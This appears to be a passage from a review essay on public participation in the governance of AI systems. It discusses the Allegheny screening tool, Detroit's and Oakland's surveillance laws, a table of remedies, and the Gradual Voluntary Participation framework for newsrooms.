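Critics have made these complaints for years, but little has changed. Pandey and Saxena (2026), in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, blame the way public agencies record participation. An agency can account only for what it has written down, and it chooses the headings for its records before anyone speaks. These headings suit comments such as "improve data security" better than "don't build this", so the agency absorbs the comments it can easily act on and loses the ones that would limit its power. Pandey and Saxena call this the legibility trap. They think more careful records won't help if the headings stay the same.

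They tested the idea on 22 documents about three American systems. One was the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which since 2016 has scored the risk to a child when someone calls a Pennsylvania county's child welfare hotline. The county wrote that community engagement had been "a priority" and counted six meetings about the project. The outside stakeholders named in its evaluation were mostly professionals, such as caseworkers, service providers and a family court judge. Families whose records the tool uses don't appear as participants in any of the documents.

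One recorded question at the meetings was whether the tool would collect new data. A more basic objection had come up in separate research with affected families, that the tool treats poverty as a sign of danger to a child. Pandey and Saxena found no official document in which the county accepted or rejected that objection. The county's ethics review focused mainly on whether the predictions were accurate.

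This fits the argument, but a simpler explanation is that the families weren't at the meetings. If so, the county had no objection from them to record, and it would have needed to change who it invited before better headings on the form could make a difference.

Detroit is a harder test because objectors there took part in the debate. The police had signed a contract for facial recognition in 2017 without public input or the city council's approval. When the council voted on extending it in September 2020, the activist Tawana Petty objected that Detroit was using racially biased technology on Black residents while "predominately white cities" banned it. Councillor James Tate answered that victims of crime wanted every available tool, and the council extended the contract.

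Pandey and Saxena say that this turned a criticism of racial surveillance into one preference among others, which the council could override. This fairly describes Tate's reply. But Petty's demand was in the public record, and the councillors almost certainly knew that opponents wanted the technology gone when they voted against the demand. Detroit is therefore good evidence that people can take part for years without result, but weaker evidence that record-keeping was the reason.

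Pandey and Saxena say that a public AI system would prove them wrong if it became accountable to a community through good workshops alone, without legal authority from outside. They found no such case in the literature they reviewed. But their method relies on documents, so it would miss some successes, such as when an official changes a model after talking with a parent and never writes down why.

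### Which remedies have people tried?

If goodwill isn't enough, participants need something the organisation can't easily ignore. In Pandey and Saxena's third case, in Oakland, California, residents who had organised against a surveillance centre got a law passed. Before the city acquires surveillance technology, the council must consider the advice of a Privacy Advisory Commission and find that the benefits outweigh the costs and that civil liberties are safe. The police must then report every year on how they use the technology.

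Oakland can't lawfully buy the technology until it has consulted the commission and justified the purchase, whereas Allegheny County decided for itself how much to consult and then described what it had done. But Oakland's commission only advises, and the elected council still decides. The commission's nine volunteers also had no full-time staff. A 2021 lawsuit alleged that the police and the City Attorney's Office had failed to hand over documents the commission had asked for.

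Detroit passed its own law in 2021, which requires a public hearing and a council vote on new surveillance technology. It has an exception for emergencies and lets the police define an emergency. Petty predicted that repeated extensions would defeat the law. Oakland's organisers had the same worry about an emergency clause in theirs. How well a binding document works therefore depends on what exceptions it allows and who checks that it is followed.

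| Remedy | Tried | Only proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Binding document | Surveillance laws in Oakland and Detroit | |
| Recurring review | Annual police reports in Oakland | Regular meetings of the encyclopedia's editors |
| Veto | A data worker's right to refuse single tasks | A veto over a whole system for the people it affects |
| Co-ownership | Groups that build systems for their own communities | Shared ownership of systems that companies or agencies run |
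| Gradual Voluntary Participation | | The whole framework |

The vetoes people had were narrow. One of Ajmani and colleagues' interviewees, a clinician who labelled therapy sessions for a mental health company, could turn down a session she found too upsetting and get another. She was much happier with her work than the moderator who had to watch war videos. But refusing a session gave her no control over what the company built. Organisations that are meant to run a system have a stronger veto, because they can decline to use it. Kim and colleagues describe a non-profit centre that chose not to use a researcher's algorithm in its daily work, though it still benefited from the rest of the project. The people affected by an organisation's use of a system rarely have that option.

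Co-ownership would go further, since owners can set the goal as well as object to it. Delgado and colleagues mention groups of African language researchers and queer AI researchers who design and evaluate systems for their own communities. Unlike participants in most of the 80 projects, these groups can choose the question. But they started their own projects rather than gaining a share in a system run by a hospital or platform. Pandey and Saxena cite that kind of shared ownership only as something other scholars have called for.

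### Gradual Voluntary Participation

Sorrentino and colleagues used their newsroom interviews to propose a framework that suits people with little time. They think Arnstein's ladder is too simple for a workplace because it ranks participation on a single scale. A reporter might spend weeks helping to design a summarising tool and take no interest in national rules on AI, while a colleague does the reverse, and neither would clearly rank higher.

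Gradual Voluntary Participation replaces the ladder with a grid. One axis is depth, which runs from defining policy, through shaping work processes and designing tools together, to building and maintaining shared resources over time. The other is scope, which runs from one newsroom to several newsrooms, the whole industry and the public. People choose a position on the grid, can move when they like and can decline to take part.

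Five principles apply everywhere on the grid. The newsroom should credit people who take part without penalising those who don't. It should review its values regularly, offer training when people need it, and keep records of who decided what. Journalists should always be able to override the AI.

The framework accounts for the interviewees' worries about workload, which many participatory projects don't, but it shows how involved people are better than how much power they have. A journalist who helps to design a tool counts as highly involved even if a manager rejects every suggestion. Sorrentino and colleagues acknowledge that the framework has no means of enforcement and that participation could remain symbolic without one. They also warn that people can be expected to take part even when participation is called voluntary, especially when managers are rushing to adopt AI. So far they have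 illustrated the framework with an imaginary newsroom but have not tried it in a real one.

### The case for leaving the last word with the organisation

Some limits on participants' power are reasonable. A patient harmed by a decision can sue the hospital, but usually can't sue the volunteers who discussed it. If the hospital has to answer for the result, it has a good claim to make the final choice, but that doesn't justify ignoring participants. It could still be required to publish their objections and its reasons for overruling them. Pandey and Saxena recommend a similar rule for public agencies, which would have to publish dissenting testimony and any demands not to use a system.

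Participants may also have a weak claim to decide for others. Delgado and colleagues point out that members of a community differ, so one teacher or one patient can't speak for all of them. Tate claimed to speak for victims of crime and Petty for Black residents under surveillance, but many people in Detroit belong to both groups. An elected council has a better claim to settle such a dispute than whoever comes to a hearing. The support for training an insurance model only on White people's data showed that participants' votes can also be unfair to people who are absent. These problems are reasons to choose participants carefully and limit what they can decide alone, but they don't show that managers represent the public any better.

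Participants can still improve a system without the power to veto it. Another of Ajmani and colleagues' interviewees built AI tools for farmers, who feared the tools would disrupt their work. He asked what they needed, built a model, let them use it and improved it with their feedback before the final release. This is one researcher's account of his own project, but the farmers plausibly noticed things he had missed.

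Staff who can disagree with a finished model have more direct influence. Pandey and Saxena cite a study of the Allegheny tool which found that the algorithm alone would have produced a 20% gap between the rates at which Black and White children were selected for investigation. Hotline workers, who could depart from the score, reduced the gap to 9%. The workers could decide what to do about each call but had no control over how the model worked, and the families had no control over either.
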